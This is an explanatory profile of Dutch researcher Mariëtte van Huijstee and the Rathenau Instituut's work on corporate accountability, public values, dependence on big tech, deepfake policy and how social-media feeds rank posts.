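# Mariëtte van Huijstee on public values and the governance of algorithms and AI

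## Who Mariëtte van Huijstee is and what the Rathenau Instituut does

Mariëtte van Huijstee is a social scientist who coordinates research at the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague. The institute does technology assessment, which means it studies the social effects of technology to support parliament and public debate. According to her staff profile, her team studies the dominant position of multinational platform companies, new technologies such as immersive technology, and the design of a future digital society.

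She came to algorithms from research on multinational companies in general, not from computer science. For more than a decade she studied how outsiders can hold these companies to account for the harm they do. Her colleagues at the institute write much of its work on algorithms and AI, and some of its texts are unsigned, so the institute's positions are not necessarily hers.

### From campaign groups to multinationals

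Van Huijstee earned her doctorate at the Copernicus Institute, Utrecht University's institute for sustainable development. Her dissertation, *Business and NGOs in interaction* (2010), examined how companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) deal with each other over corporate social responsibility, the idea that a company is responsible for its effects on people and the environment. Her profiles date the doctorate to 2009, but the university's catalogue gives the award date as 16 April 2010.

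Two articles with her supervisor, Pieter Glasbergen, show van Huijstee's interest in how companies and NGOs deal with each other. *The practice of stakeholder dialogue between multinationals and NGOs* (2008) looks for patterns in the talks that the two sides had begun to hold. *NGO's Moving Business* compares two campaigns that targeted the same company on the same issue at the same time. One used "symbolic gain" and the other "symbolic damage", which roughly means that one offered the company a better reputation and the other threatened it with a worse one. The article examines what influence the two strategies had and how they affected each other.

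She then became a senior researcher at SOMO, a Dutch centre that studies multinationals. She also chaired the CSR Platform, a network that SOMO coordinates, and taught at the Open University, where she developed a course on corporate responsibility.

At SOMO she followed the development of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard for how states and companies should prevent and repair harm to people's rights. John Ruggie, the UN's special representative, presented the final text in 2011. In SOMO's *Behavioural guidelines for companies for approval to the UN Human Rights Council*, she credited Ruggie with starting a debate that governments, businesses, unions and campaigners all supported. But she said the framework was "not enforceable, unfortunately", and that no single body could regulate business worldwide. She also objected to principle 24, which lets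 a company facing several harms decide which to tackle first. She thought companies should avoid being involved in so many infringements that they need a list of priorities. SOMO attributed the late addition of principles 23 and 24 to successful corporate lobbying.

Nobody could enforce the principles, so their effect depended largely on who used them. Van Huijstee wrote a manual for civil society groups, *How to use the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2012), with Ricco and Ceresna-Chaturvedi, two colleagues from NGOs abroad. She said in SOMO's *More than 18 months after endorsement of 'Guiding Principles'* that such groups needed practical methods for holding companies and governments to the principles.

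### *Mind the Gap*

In July 2020 a consortium of ten or eleven members (SOMO gives both numbers), led by SOMO, launched *Mind the Gap*, a website on how companies avoid responsibility for human rights abuses and environmental damage. *Achter de macht van big tech* (2025), a report van Huijstee co-wrote with van Eeden, Karstens and colleagues, lists her as first author of the *Mind the Gap* study. SOMO credits the published summary, also titled *Mind the Gap*, to her colleague Lydia de Leeuw.

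Research on corporate abuse usually documents the damage companies cause. In their launch article, *Five strategies corporations use to avoid responsibility for human rights abuses*, de Leeuw, Patz and van Huijstee argue that such evidence is often not enough to make a company change, because without robust regulation the company can obscure its involvement and leave society with the consequences. The consortium therefore studied how companies avoid responsibility.

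Mind the Gap's *Defining a harmful strategy* defines the term as any series of actions through which a company ends up avoiding responsibility for its impact on human rights or the environment. The definition rests on an economic argument that harm is often a by-product of the pursuit of profit. Society bears the cost of that harm, and the company needs further strategies to avoid bearing it itself.

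The researchers began with brainstorming sessions among staff of all the partner organisations, which produced a first list. They then reviewed literature, did desk and field research, and sorted what they found, partly by the moment at which a company uses a strategy and partly by the institution or group it is aimed at. Academics and other civil society groups reviewed the result. The consortium also put it before more than 50 people at a UN forum in 2018 and more than 20 at a European meeting in 2019. Out of this came five strategies with 25 forms, which SOMO's *Mind the Gap* (2020) summarises:

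| Strategy | Forms | What companies do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constructing deniability | 5 | Hide behind complex supply chains, outsource risky work or recruitment, withdraw irresponsibly, refuse to disclose information |
| Avoiding liability through judicial strategies | 5 | Drag out proceedings, shop for a favourable jurisdiction, shield the parent company, settle before a court can set a precedent, take states to arbitration |
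| Distracting and obfuscating stakeholders | 6 | Consult communities for show, spread distorted information, commit fraud, manipulate research, abuse certification standards, divert complaints into company-run procedures |
| Undermining defenders and communities | 5 | Attack, sue or criminalise critics, divide communities, undermine unions |
| Utilising state power | 4 | Exploit gaps that states leave, lobby against regulation, side with repressive institutions, call in state security forces |

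One case is the Brumadinho dam in Brazil, which collapsed in 2019 and killed over 270 people. The mining company Vale had repeatedly given assurances that the dam met all safety requirements. According to a partner organisation, Brazilian prosecutors gathered evidence that Vale had sought certification while knowing of severe risks.

According to Mind the Gap's *Gathering examples*, the consortium included a case only if the conduct was recent or part of a continuing conflict, the conduct formed a pattern, and at least two sources supported the example. By the project's own account, the companies could also comment on drafts and correct them. These are sensible safeguards against error in a single case, but the collection is not a representative sample, because the consortium chose cases that fitted its framework. It is therefore good evidence that companies use these strategies but weak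 evidence of how often they do, even though SOMO writes of their "wide prevalence".

The consortium is also somewhat inconsistent about intention. Van Huijstee said at the launch that companies may not always design these strategies to escape responsibility, and the definition depends on the result. Yet the consortium excluded harmful advertising because its aim is to win customers, and tax avoidance because it is aimed purely at profit. A stricter reader could ask the consortium to use only aim or only result as the test.

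Many of the strategies are legal, and managers and their advisers widely accept them. In her conclusion, Van Huijstee therefore called on policy makers to close the "governance gaps", where rules or enforcement fall short and a company can escape responsibility.

Her later work on technology companies has one documented link to this earlier work. Van Eeden and colleagues open their chapter on strategies by citing *Mind the Gap* for the point that multinationals have various ways to enlarge and secure their market position. They mention tax planning, lobbying and litigation, then concentrate on four strategies they consider typical of big tech: expansion into other markets and other parts of the production chain, practices that affect competition, closing off data, and political power.

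Any further parallel is an inference. "Political power" in the 2025 report includes lobbying and closeness to a government, and both have counterparts under "utilising state power" in *Mind the Gap*. Closing off data slightly resembles refusing to disclose, but a platform that withholds data mostly keeps users and competitors dependent on it, while a company that withholds documents about a supplier hides its part in a harm. The 2025 report is also largely about tactics that strengthen a market position, which *Mind the Gap* left out unless they also served to avoid responsibility. The general habit of treating company conduct as a pattern that existing rules fail to stop is more likely to have carried over.

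*De toekomst van online platformen* (2021), the Rathenau Instituut's briefing on the draft Digital Services Act, also says the draft missed an opportunity by not referring to the UN principles or the OECD's guidelines for multinationals. In a consultation on a Dutch bill about due diligence (a company's duty to look for harm in its own operations and supply chain), the institute advised lawmakers to keep to the six steps of the OECD guidelines. It is unknown whether van Huijstee wrote either text. The European Science-Media Hub's profile *Mariëtte van Huijstee* describes her as an expert on these norms, so it is reasonable to guess that she influenced the two texts, but this is unconfirmed.

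### The Rathenau Instituut

The institute dates from 1986. Its directors write in the annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), that cabinet and parliament gave it the task of supporting and enriching democratic debate and decision-making about technology and innovation. They trace the idea to the institute's namesake, Gerhart Rathenau, who wanted citizens to have a say in the social consequences of technology. About 60 people work there. They advise both chambers of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament, on request and on their own initiative, according to the institute's *About us* page.

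The institute is publicly funded and calls itself independent, with its own board and a work programme it draws up itself. But it belongs to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, and it agrees the duration of its programme lines with the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, which also commissioned the evaluation of its work in 2024. It also does research at the request of public bodies. One recent case suggests that this need not make it compliant. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD asked how digital developments might change human interaction over ten years and what that would mean for its work. The institute's researchers advised the legislature, among other things, to limit the use of new data sources and clarify oversight.

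Van Huijstee's work reaches politicians in several formats, some of which are better evidence of what she thinks than others. Reports present the research in full. The report *Achter de macht van big tech* names its four authors, explains its method in an appendix, lists the experts consulted and supports its claims with 98 footnotes. Its restrained conclusion is that the power of big tech companies calls for checks and balances, and that policy makers should examine whether their measures address the causes of that power.

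A message to parliament (*Bericht aan het parlement*) is a short briefing that members receive before a debate. It is based on existing research but is much more direct than that research. In *Reactie op de NDS* (2025), a message on the government's digitalisation strategy, the Rathenau Instituut urged members to prioritise a debate on fundamental reform of the digital infrastructure and the business models that go with it. The institute also gave them a question about the steps the government was taking.

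The parliamentary committee for Digital Affairs invited experts to a round table on 13 February 2025 to answer its questions about the government's digital sovereignty. The Rathenau Instituut submitted a three-page paper, *Position paper Rondetafelgesprek inzake digitale soevereiniteit bij de Rijksoverheid* (2025), with four recommendations for policy and five for purchasing. A photograph in the annual report shows van Huijstee at the table. The paper has no named author, so its recommendations are the institute's position, which she helped to represent.

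Members of parliament can also commission research. In 2025 the House of Representatives asked for a study of online tracking, and the responsible state secretary replied in December that he took the institute's concerns seriously. His reply is evidence that the government listened to the institute, but not that it changed its policy.

### Public values

Public values are a recurring theme in the institute's work on digital technology. These are the things a society wants protected no matter who supplies the technology, such as privacy, autonomy, equal treatment, safety and democratic control. The concept is meant to identify problems that a satisfied customer may miss, such as school software that treats some pupils worse than others.

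In the institute's work on digitalisation, the approach goes back to *Opwaarderen* ("Upgrading", 2017) by Linda Kool, Jelte Timmer, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est. Van Huijstee was not a co-author. José van Dijck, Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal had used the term "public values" a year earlier in the subtitle of a book on the platform society.

A Senate motion of September 2014 prompted this work. Senators suspected that digitalisation put important values at stake and wanted to know whether the country needed a commission to advise on its ethical side. Kool and colleagues confirmed the suspicion and named four values under pressure: privacy, equal treatment, autonomy and human dignity. They called these values closely related to fundamental and human rights.

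One of their examples is software that helped American judges estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, which turned out to discriminate in some cases. Another is software that predicts where crime will occur. It can reinforce its own predictions, because more police in a district record more offences, and the program uses those records to predict still more crime there. They also asked whether judges or doctors in different provinces might reach different decisions merely because their employers had bought different systems.

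Next they mapped who in the Netherlands was dealing with such problems, and found five blind spots:

- Politicians and ministries were slow to turn new ethical questions into policy, and coordination between departments was poor.
- The protection of fundamental and human rights had not kept up with digital technology.
- Supervisory authorities needed strengthening and had to coordinate with one another.
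- Developers of digital products had new responsibilities that still needed working out.
- Society lacked an organised counter-voice, meaning strong civil society groups, citizens with the necessary knowledge, and public debate.

Privacy had stricter European rules and a regulator with growing powers, while equal treatment, dignity and autonomy got only limited attention. Sometimes existing law covered a problem but nobody applied it, because people were confused about which rules held in a digital setting.

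Kool and colleagues were lukewarm about the commission. They thought it could not close these gaps alone and that politicians might use it to "park" the problem. They proposed an interdepartmental working group, stronger supervisors, a national dialogue, regular debates in both chambers, and an agreement between companies, government and civil society.

The list of values has never been fixed. The 2017 publication introduced its four with "such as". The 2025 position paper mentions privacy, safety and sustainability, and the institute's energy researchers add inclusion and strategic autonomy. This flexibility makes the concept easy to apply in different fields, but a list cannot settle what should happen when two values conflict. Van Huijstee used the same language in an April 2025 interview with the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5, which the annual report quotes. She said that dependence on a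 few technology companies makes it harder for Dutch society to steer by its own values.

Since 2017 the European Union has written part of this protection into law. Three acts matter most here:

- The Digital Markets Act regulates the market conduct of "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that other businesses need in order to reach their customers.
- The Digital Services Act sets rules on transparency, due process and accountability for how platforms moderate what users post, a description that follows *Platform lobbying*, an article on how companies tried to influence the law.
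- The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, with bans on some uses and duties for the makers and users of others.

These laws and the GDPR, the EU's privacy regulation, are part of what the institute calls the Digital Rulebook. The protection they offer may not last. *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland*, the Rathenau Instituut's note for the Dutch government under Rob Jetten, warned that European plans to simplify these laws must not come at the expense of citizens' rights.

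## The power of large technology companies and how to depend on them less

In July 2025 the Rathenau Instituut published three works on how Dutch public organisations depend on "big tech", its term for Apple, Alphabet (Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The report *Achter de macht van big tech* ("Behind the power of big tech") explains how these companies became so powerful. A poster shows signs of dependence in five public sectors, and a policy report lists what governments and buyers can do about it. Van Huijstee co-wrote both reports.

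Digital dependence here means that an organisation cannot do its work without the services of a few technology companies. Digital autonomy means having control over the digital services one uses, or a real choice among them.

### Where the power comes from

The research ran from spring 2022 to summer 2025. Van Eeden and colleagues read academic, policy and journalistic sources, consulted more than fifty experts and policy makers, and held two expert sessions. The trade association NLdigital sat on the advisory committee until late in the project, when the institute removed it for breaking agreements on confidentiality.

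The institute also asked the five companies to check the analysis for factual errors. The companies found some, which the researchers corrected, but they also called the analysis biased and said it overstated the similarities between very different businesses. The institute answered that it was studying dependence on a few suppliers, and that the similarities mattered most for that question.

The companies have a point, since Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, while Apple earns most of its from devices. None of the experts listed in the appendix works for any of the five companies. The report also synthesizes existing research, so it is more useful for understanding how the companies' power builds up than for judging how much each cause contributes.

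The authors start from the digital stack, a model of the layers that make digital services work. From bottom to top these are raw materials, chips, networks, devices, cloud, software, and data and AI. They take the model from *EuroStack*, a 2025 study by Bria, Timmers and Gernone that identifies the key companies in each layer. Each of the five turns up in more than one:

| Company | Layers | Examples |
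| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 4 | SageMaker (AI), Marketplace (software), Amazon Web Services (cloud), Alexa (devices) |
| Microsoft | 3 | Copilot (AI), Windows and Office (software), Azure (cloud) |
| Google | 3 | Gemini (AI), Search and Android (software), Google Cloud |
| Apple | 2 | iOS (software), iPhone (devices) |
| Meta | 2 | Llama (AI), Instagram and WhatsApp (software) |

The count measures breadth, not size. Amazon's four layers do not make it twice as powerful as Apple.

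According to the authors, these positions began with self-reinforcing effects. Every new user makes a social network more valuable to its other users, and a large audience attracts advertisers (network effects). Software costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy, so a platform can add millions of users cheaply (scale effects). Data about how people use a service help the company improve it, which brings in more users and more data (learning effects).

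This kind of success gives the companies resources that few others have. Alphabet, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had the money to buy 329 companies between 2015 and 2021, nearly one a month each on average. Another resource is computing power. In early 2025, Amazon had 30% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 12%, while the next company, Alibaba, had 4%. The large technology companies also hold large amounts of data that nobody else can use, and they can pay enough to attract scarce experts.

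The resources in turn pay for the four strategies already mentioned:

- Integration means buying competitors, as Facebook did with Instagram and WhatsApp, or moving into other parts of the production chain, as Apple did by combining the phone, its operating system and the only app store.
- Some practices hinder competitors. The British regulator Ofcom found in 2023 that cloud customers paid high fees to move their data elsewhere and ran into technical obstacles when combining services.
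- Closing off data makes it hard for users to take their photos or conversations to another service.
- Political influence includes lobbying and, more recently, closeness to the Trump administration. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules that hold back American companies.

Microsoft shows how these causes connect. It used its strong position in office software to expand into the cloud. It then invested billions in OpenAI and used OpenAI's models for Copilot, its AI assistant. Copilot is now part of the office software, which gives customers another reason to stay.

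The authors expect AI to strengthen big tech further. Developing a base model, the general model on which developers build applications, takes a great deal of computing power, and so does running a model for millions of users. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that turning a base model into a usable application takes less and less computing power. But they expect that as more base models become freely available, the advantage will shift to adapting them, which requires good data. Smaller AI companies will then want to work with the owners of such data, who can set the terms.

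This account explains well why leading companies tend to stay ahead, but there are exceptions. TikTok became a major social network even though Facebook and Instagram already had far more users. The account's phrase "winner takes all" is therefore too strong as a general rule.

### What public organisations lose

The harm that concerns the authors most is gradual. In van Eeden, Karstens and van Huijstee (2025), in *Koers zetten richting digitale autonomie*, the policy report, they describe five signs that public organisations are losing control of their core work:

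- They do not know well how the technology works.
- Their own technical knowledge declines, because IT staff mostly set up and support products that others run.
- They have less control over how systems behave, including updates and security.
- They have fewer suppliers to choose from.
- They have little room to negotiate.

For schools, this means that Google and Microsoft help decide how a digital classroom works and which ideas about teaching it reflects. In healthcare, big tech companies work with the suppliers of electronic patient records, which narrows a hospital's choice. Newsrooms depend on search engines and social media to reach readers. The Rathenau Instituut's poster *Signalen van toenemende afhankelijkheid van big tech* (2025) adds that journalists use AI tools to write headlines, translate texts and produce newsletters. It also notes that ministries, municipalities, parliament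 and supervisory authorities all use Microsoft's cloud.

Van Eeden said in *From digital dependence to digital autonomy*, an English article by the Rathenau Instituut about the research, that the authority of teachers, civil servants and journalists over how they do their work may come under pressure. In her AT5 interview, van Huijstee applied the same idea to Dutch society as a whole.

Dependence also brings the risk of sudden outages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers worldwide, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. American authorities can also demand data that American companies store in Europe. Van Eeden and colleagues cite research that found only a small chance of access under the CLOUD Act, but they consider the risk under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act harder to estimate.

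Their most striking case is the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Its chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on the court. They call the sanctions a possible cause of the lost access in one passage and a probable cause in another. According to Dialogic (2026), a report on big tech in Dutch education, culture and science, the court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft 365 with OpenDesk, a European open-source alternative.

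The evidence for gradual loss of control is weaker than for these sudden risks. The Rathenau Instituut acknowledges in *Verantwoording Praatplaat Digitale afhankelijkheid in beeld* (2025), which lists the poster's sources, that there is little research on Dutch public sectors and there are few recent figures on usage. The poster therefore collects warnings from journalists and experts and does not measure dependence. A year later, Dialogic found that many sectors still lacked a good picture of their dependence, its risks, and how those risks compare with the benefits.

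It is also unclear whether the quality of the work suffers. The policy report quotes Niels Kerssens, who studies platforms in education at Utrecht University, as saying that nobody had shown digital teaching to be either better or worse. The argument about loss of control is therefore mainly about who decides, since a school can lose its say over how it teaches without its pupils learning less.

### An illustration: a school tries to leave

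In this example with invented figures, a secondary school pays €30,000 a year for an office suite. The choice is easy, because one contract covers email, documents, storage and logins. A year later the supplier adds an AI assistant through an update. Teachers start using it for lesson plans and feedback. The school's IT administrator, who used to run its servers, now mostly manages accounts and settings.

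In the fourth year the school objects to the way the assistant handles pupils' data and wants to stop using it. A competitor offers a similar service for the same price, but to switch, the school would have to convert its documents, replace the login that its other teaching software relies on, retrain staff, and find separate suppliers for some functions. Teachers may also lose the instructions they have saved in the assistant.

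Suppose all this costs €60,000. If the school board plans three years ahead, the current supplier can charge up to €20,000 a year more than the competitor before switching would save the school money. This situation, in which a customer can change supplier only at high cost or with great difficulty, is called vendor lock-in. If open standards halved the cost of switching, the supplier could charge only €10,000 a year more. Schools that never switch would benefit too, because their supplier would have less room to raise prices.

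Parts of this story have happened. According to van Eeden and colleagues, Microsoft automatically installed Copilot for users at Dutch education and research institutions without following the applicable privacy rules.

### Three strategies and four groups of measures

The policy report distinguishes three strategies for reducing dependence on big tech: restricting its power, strengthening the position of its customers, and making customers independent of it. According to the report, only the third creates digital autonomy.

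The main example of restricting power is the Digital Markets Act, under which the European Commission fined Apple and Meta in April 2025. Such rules make it easier for competitors to enter the market, but a public organisation becomes less dependent only when it buys from those competitors. According to the paper, the act could also protect existing gatekeepers, because its rules for them are so strict that new ones may be slow to form in Europe.

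They are not satisfied with competition law either, because it has not yet meaningfully reduced the dominance of big tech. They do not take sides in the scholarly debate about whether authorities should make better use of it or lawmakers should revise it, but recommend that the Commission have the options studied. In its position paper of February 2025, the Rathenau Instituut had already recommended using competition law and tightening it if necessary. It also wanted to require large platforms to let users move their data and to work with other services.

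Reijer Passchier, a professor of law who also advised on the research, told a Senate meeting in May 2025 that large companies can treat a fine as a business cost, especially when it comes seven years after the offence. Small competitors, he said, have to hire lawyers before they can build anything (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst*, 2025). He still favoured regulation, but thought it would work only if governments also became less dependent on the companies they regulate.

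Dutch schools and universities tried to strengthen their position as customers. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using Google Workspace because of privacy problems. SURF and SIVON, the education sector's IT cooperatives, then negotiated with Google and Microsoft on its behalf. Google stopped some forms of data collection and specified what it would use data for. After more talks, SURF concluded in July 2023 that institutions could keep using Google Workspace.

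The paper calls this a success but also a sign of weakness, since customers should not need to negotiate to make a supplier obey the law. The schools also kept buying from the same companies, which may have encouraged others to do so. This criticism is fair about dependence, but pupils gained better privacy within a few years, and a new supplier probably could not have replaced Google that quickly.

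To build independence, the authors propose four groups of measures.

**Procurement.** Boards should treat the purchase of IT as a strategic decision and make digital autonomy one of the criteria. Utrecht University did something similar when it scored bids for a new learning management system on public values. Buyers should count the cost of leaving and of future price rises, split up large contracts so that smaller companies can bid, keep enough technical staff, and have a tested exit plan. An earlier briefing, the Rathenau Instituut's *Voorzie in digitale autonomie* (2025), recommended such a plan for services that have no alternative yet. The policy report also suggests that at least one public body, such as a ministry, should keep working with a service from outside big tech that others could adopt in an emergency.

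**Equal conditions.** Regulators should enforce the EU's digital laws, and the government should promote open standards, which let products from different suppliers work together. Central government must already use them unless it can justify an exception, but public bodies ask for them in only half of the relevant cases.

**Knowledge.** The government should find out how dependent public organisations are, what they pay, and what prevents them from switching.

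Parliament has to decide how much autonomy it wants. A modest option is an emergency service for one sector in one layer of the stack, while the most ambitious is a complete European stack. Parliament should also consider which public services need to be digital at all.

Van Huijstee took an earlier version of these ideas to the parliamentary round table of February 2025. The agenda, the Tweede Kamer's *Digitale soevereiniteit bij de Rijksoverheid* (2025), lists her as the institute's speaker, in a session with Passchier and Paul Timmers, a co-author of *EuroStack*. The institute's paper for the meeting distinguishes the government's role as a user of digital services from its duty to protect the public interest when schools or other organisations use them, so a policy for the government's own cloud covers only part of the problem.

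In June 2025 the House of Representatives adopted a motion calling for at least 30% of the government's cloud services to be Dutch or European by 2029. But in April 2026 the Rathenau Instituut warned parliament, in *Digitale infrastructuur en autonomie*, that dependence on the United States seemed to be growing in the short term. It cited moves to American cloud services by the tax authority and the House itself, and an American takeover affecting DigiD, the login system for Dutch public services. The institute asked whether the government could reverse such takeovers, and how much room procurement law already leaves for other suppliers. On the second question, some experts think buyers could do much more under the current rules, while others fear that broader criteria would soon amount to illegal favouritism towards European companies.

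### The AI market of 2026 as a test

The 2025 report predicted that AI would strengthen the five companies. Since then Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which is among the five, have become leading developers of AI models. Chinese companies and Mistral in France have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The progress of companies outside the five suggests that big tech's hold is less firm than the report implies.

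But these outsiders grew with the help of big tech. Van Eeden and colleagues note that Microsoft invested in OpenAI and, together with Nvidia, supplied its supercomputers. By 2025 Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic and provided it with computing power. A successful AI developer is also a large customer of cloud companies, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google can profit even when a competitor makes the better model.

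Capital is probably the weaker of these two ties, because a developer with large revenues can raise money from other investors. Computing power is harder to replace, although a developer that rents it from several companies has a much better bargaining position than a school with one supplier. The prediction has therefore been more accurate for the cloud than for AI models.

Open-weight models are a more serious challenge to the argument. A hospital or ministry can run one on its own computers or with a Dutch hosting company, and the developer cannot switch it off remotely. This makes lock-in much weaker in the AI layer but does little for the layers below, where the same ministry may still rely on Microsoft for documents, email and logins. Built-in assistants also have an advantage regardless of model quality, because they are already in the software people use. Amazon, one of the five,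 can give Ergo away and still earn money from customers who run it in Amazon's cloud.

The list of five companies is thus more out of date than the argument. A public body that cannot work without a model from Anthropic or OpenAI is also digitally dependent. In line with this broader view, the institute warned in its message of April 2026 against any new concentration that would let a few companies shape the future of AI. It also objected that mostly businesses were heard in the political debate on AI, and wanted teachers, care workers and translators to have a say.

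### Cost, quality and the danger of European giants

The most practical objection is that alternatives may be more expensive or less convenient. Big tech sells complete packages that European suppliers cannot yet match, so an organisation that leaves may have to combine several services that work less well together. Van Eeden and colleagues accept this objection but ask buyers to tolerate these drawbacks for a time in return for more control, better privacy protection and more choice later. They expect quality to improve as more customers switch.

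They give one good example, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which moved 30,000 civil servants' computers from Microsoft to open-source software. This shows that a large switch is possible, but they don't report what it cost or how satisfied the users are, and they don't estimate what a switch would cost in the Netherlands.

A single school also has good reason to wait before switching, because the first organisations to switch pay the most and get the least mature products, while later ones benefit from the improvements. The proposal to combine the demand of many public bodies is a sensible answer, but one large contract tends to attract large suppliers. To limit this risk, the proposal calls for buyers to design such contracts so that big tech is not the only possible winner and no new supplier becomes dominant.

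The Rathenau Instituut notes that the Dutch coalition agreement of January 2026 calls digital dependence too great and follows Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. Passchier told the Senate that Draghi wanted a European big tech, and warned that this would give Europe the same problem in thirty years. Van Huijstee and her co-authors agree that a dominant European company could also deprive public organisations of control. They want several full alternatives, so that a single failure or policy change does not affect everyone.

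The plan's own explanation of power suggests why it would be difficult to carry out. If network and scale effects favour the largest company, a market with several equal suppliers will not stay that way by itself. Open standards can solve part of the problem. People with different email providers can write to each other, so no provider keeps the network effect to itself. Documents, storage and messaging could work the same way, and the plan is convincing for these. It is less convincing for developing base models, because no standard removes the need for enormous computing power, which favours a few large developers in Europe as much as in the United States.

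## Human rights, online platforms and democratic control of algorithms

In 2021 van Huijstee was the first author of a study for the European Parliament on deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings in which AI makes people appear to say or do things they never said or did. She told the European Science-Media Hub that people know software can alter photographs, but most still take a video as proof of what happened, and the same goes for sound. She said that if her daughter rang in distress and asked for money, she would have to stop herself from acting before checking who was calling.

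She also thought that the mere possibility of deepfakes does damage. Two Dutch public figures had said such unexpected things on the news that viewers suspected a deepfake, but both statements were real.

### Where the law can act against deepfakes

Van Huijstee, Van Boheemen and colleagues reviewed research and existing rules and interviewed nine experts for *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021). They distinguish psychological harm (such as bullying and sexual extortion), financial harm (such as fraud) and societal harm (such as election manipulation).

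One deepfake can cause several of these harms. In one of their scenarios, a foreign intelligence service spreads a video in which European health ministers seem to admit that they are withholding vaccines. Angry citizens could endanger the ministers, and many people would still distrust them even after the video was proved false. In another, a fake recording presented in court could help convict an innocent person. A guilty person could also dismiss a real recording as fake, which legal scholars call the "liar's dividend".

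The study lists five points at which policy makers can intervene:

| Point | Who is involved | Examples of measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Companies that provide the tools | Legal duties for providers, stricter rules for high-risk tools |
| Creation | People who make deepfakes | Clearer labelling rules, bans on some uses |
| Circulation | Platforms | Detection software, openness about removals, slower spread |
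| Target | The person depicted | Support for victims, stronger data protection authorities |
| Audience | Viewers | Labels for trustworthy sources, media literacy |

No single measure covers every case. An intelligence service will not label its own forgery, and small changes in how a fake is produced can make detection software much less reliable. Victims of fake pornography have legal rights, but they are hard to enforce because the perpetrator is often anonymous and it is up to the victim to act.

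In the European Science-Media Hub's *Fighting abusive deepfakes* (2021), Van Huijstee considered a full ban on deepfakes disproportionate, because they have good uses in media, medicine and education, but thought a ban might be justified for non-consensual pornography and political disinformation campaigns. She wanted the law to make platforms label deepfakes automatically and let uploaders contest the label. She expected this to work better than the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. She also wanted primary schools to teach children to check sources the way journalists do.

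Van Huijstee feared that deepfakes would play a decisive role in fake news, and so far she has been only partly right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, writes that synthetic media have entered politics but that their uses go far beyond disinformation. According to the Dutch government's *Commissiebrief Sociale Media en Inmenging* (2026), AI-generated material made up about 1.3% of content in the October 2025 election but drew 23 times more interaction than posts without AI. That figure doesn't measure deception, since an AI-generated post need not mislead anyone. The difference in interaction may also exist because popular accounts use AI more often.

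The evidence on sexual deepfakes was much clearer from the start. In 2019, the company Deeptrace counted about 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Van Huijstee pointed to an app that "undressed" women in photographs but did not work on men. In her view, such apps harm society as well as the women pictured when hundreds of thousands of people install them.

### How a feed ranks posts

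Much of a deepfake's effect depends on how many people see it, and on social media a recommendation algorithm largely decides that. Ex, Van Eeden and colleagues (2026), in *Scrolling towards the ballot box*, the English version of *Scrollend naar de stembus*, explain how these algorithms work. Van Huijstee is one of the four main authors. They describe five steps:

1. The platform moderates content, which means it removes or restricts posts that break its rules.
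2. It trains a model on earlier posts and on how users reacted to them.
3. The model makes a rough selection for each user, based on what that user or similar users liked before.
4. It ranks the selected posts by how likely the user is to react to them.
5. The user's reactions become new training data.

In the fourth step, the platform predicts the probability of each kind of reaction, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023. The table applies some of them to two posts with invented probabilities:

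| Reaction | Weight | Post A explains how to vote | Post B insults a politician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 5% |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Negative reaction, such as blocking the author | −74 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Report to the platform | −369 | 0% | 0.05% |
| **Score** | | **0.26** | **0.66** |

More people like post A, but post B ranks higher because a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. The penalties can reverse this ranking. If the chance of a report rose to 0.2%, post B would score only 0.11. The ranking therefore depends on weights the company chooses.

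Companies have a commercial reason to rank posts by expected reactions, or "engagement", because they earn more from advertising when people spend more time on their platforms. In an experiment in 2020, people with a roughly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram than people with the usual feed.

The feed harms users by learning from impulses they may not endorse. In a 2025 experiment that Ex and colleagues cite, Milli and colleagues found that X's algorithm amplified angry and sad posts and made users feel worse about people with other political views. Users did not like the political posts it recommended. The feed can also harm public debate, because people who post a lot can gain too much influence, and anyone with many fake accounts can produce the likes and replies that the algorithm rewards.

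"Amplified" here always means shown more than under some other way of ranking. No ranking is neutral; even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. The choice of comparison therefore matters when assessing the claim that algorithms favour the political right. Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm did so in six of seven countries, but Bouchaud found that the effect disappeared for members of the European Parliament once he adjusted for users' own preferences.

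### Design as a question of rights

Van Huijstee also co-wrote *Inclusief online* (Nieuwenhuizen, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2025), a study of how design affects people who are often targets of online hate. It uses the experiences of LGBTQI+ people as its case because they suffer a lot of abuse online but also gain a lot from meeting others there. The study draws on more than 130 publications, conversations with thirty experts, and design sessions.

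The Rathenau Instituut's *Inclusive online (summary)* (2025) identifies five conditions for an inclusive online environment: room for self-expression, room for connection, safety and privacy, control, and inclusive moderation. According to the summary, whether a platform meets them depends largely on "upstream" choices, such as who owns the platform and how it earns money. These shape "downstream" choices, such as what data the platform collects and what its screens look like. A limit on screen time changes only the downstream choices.

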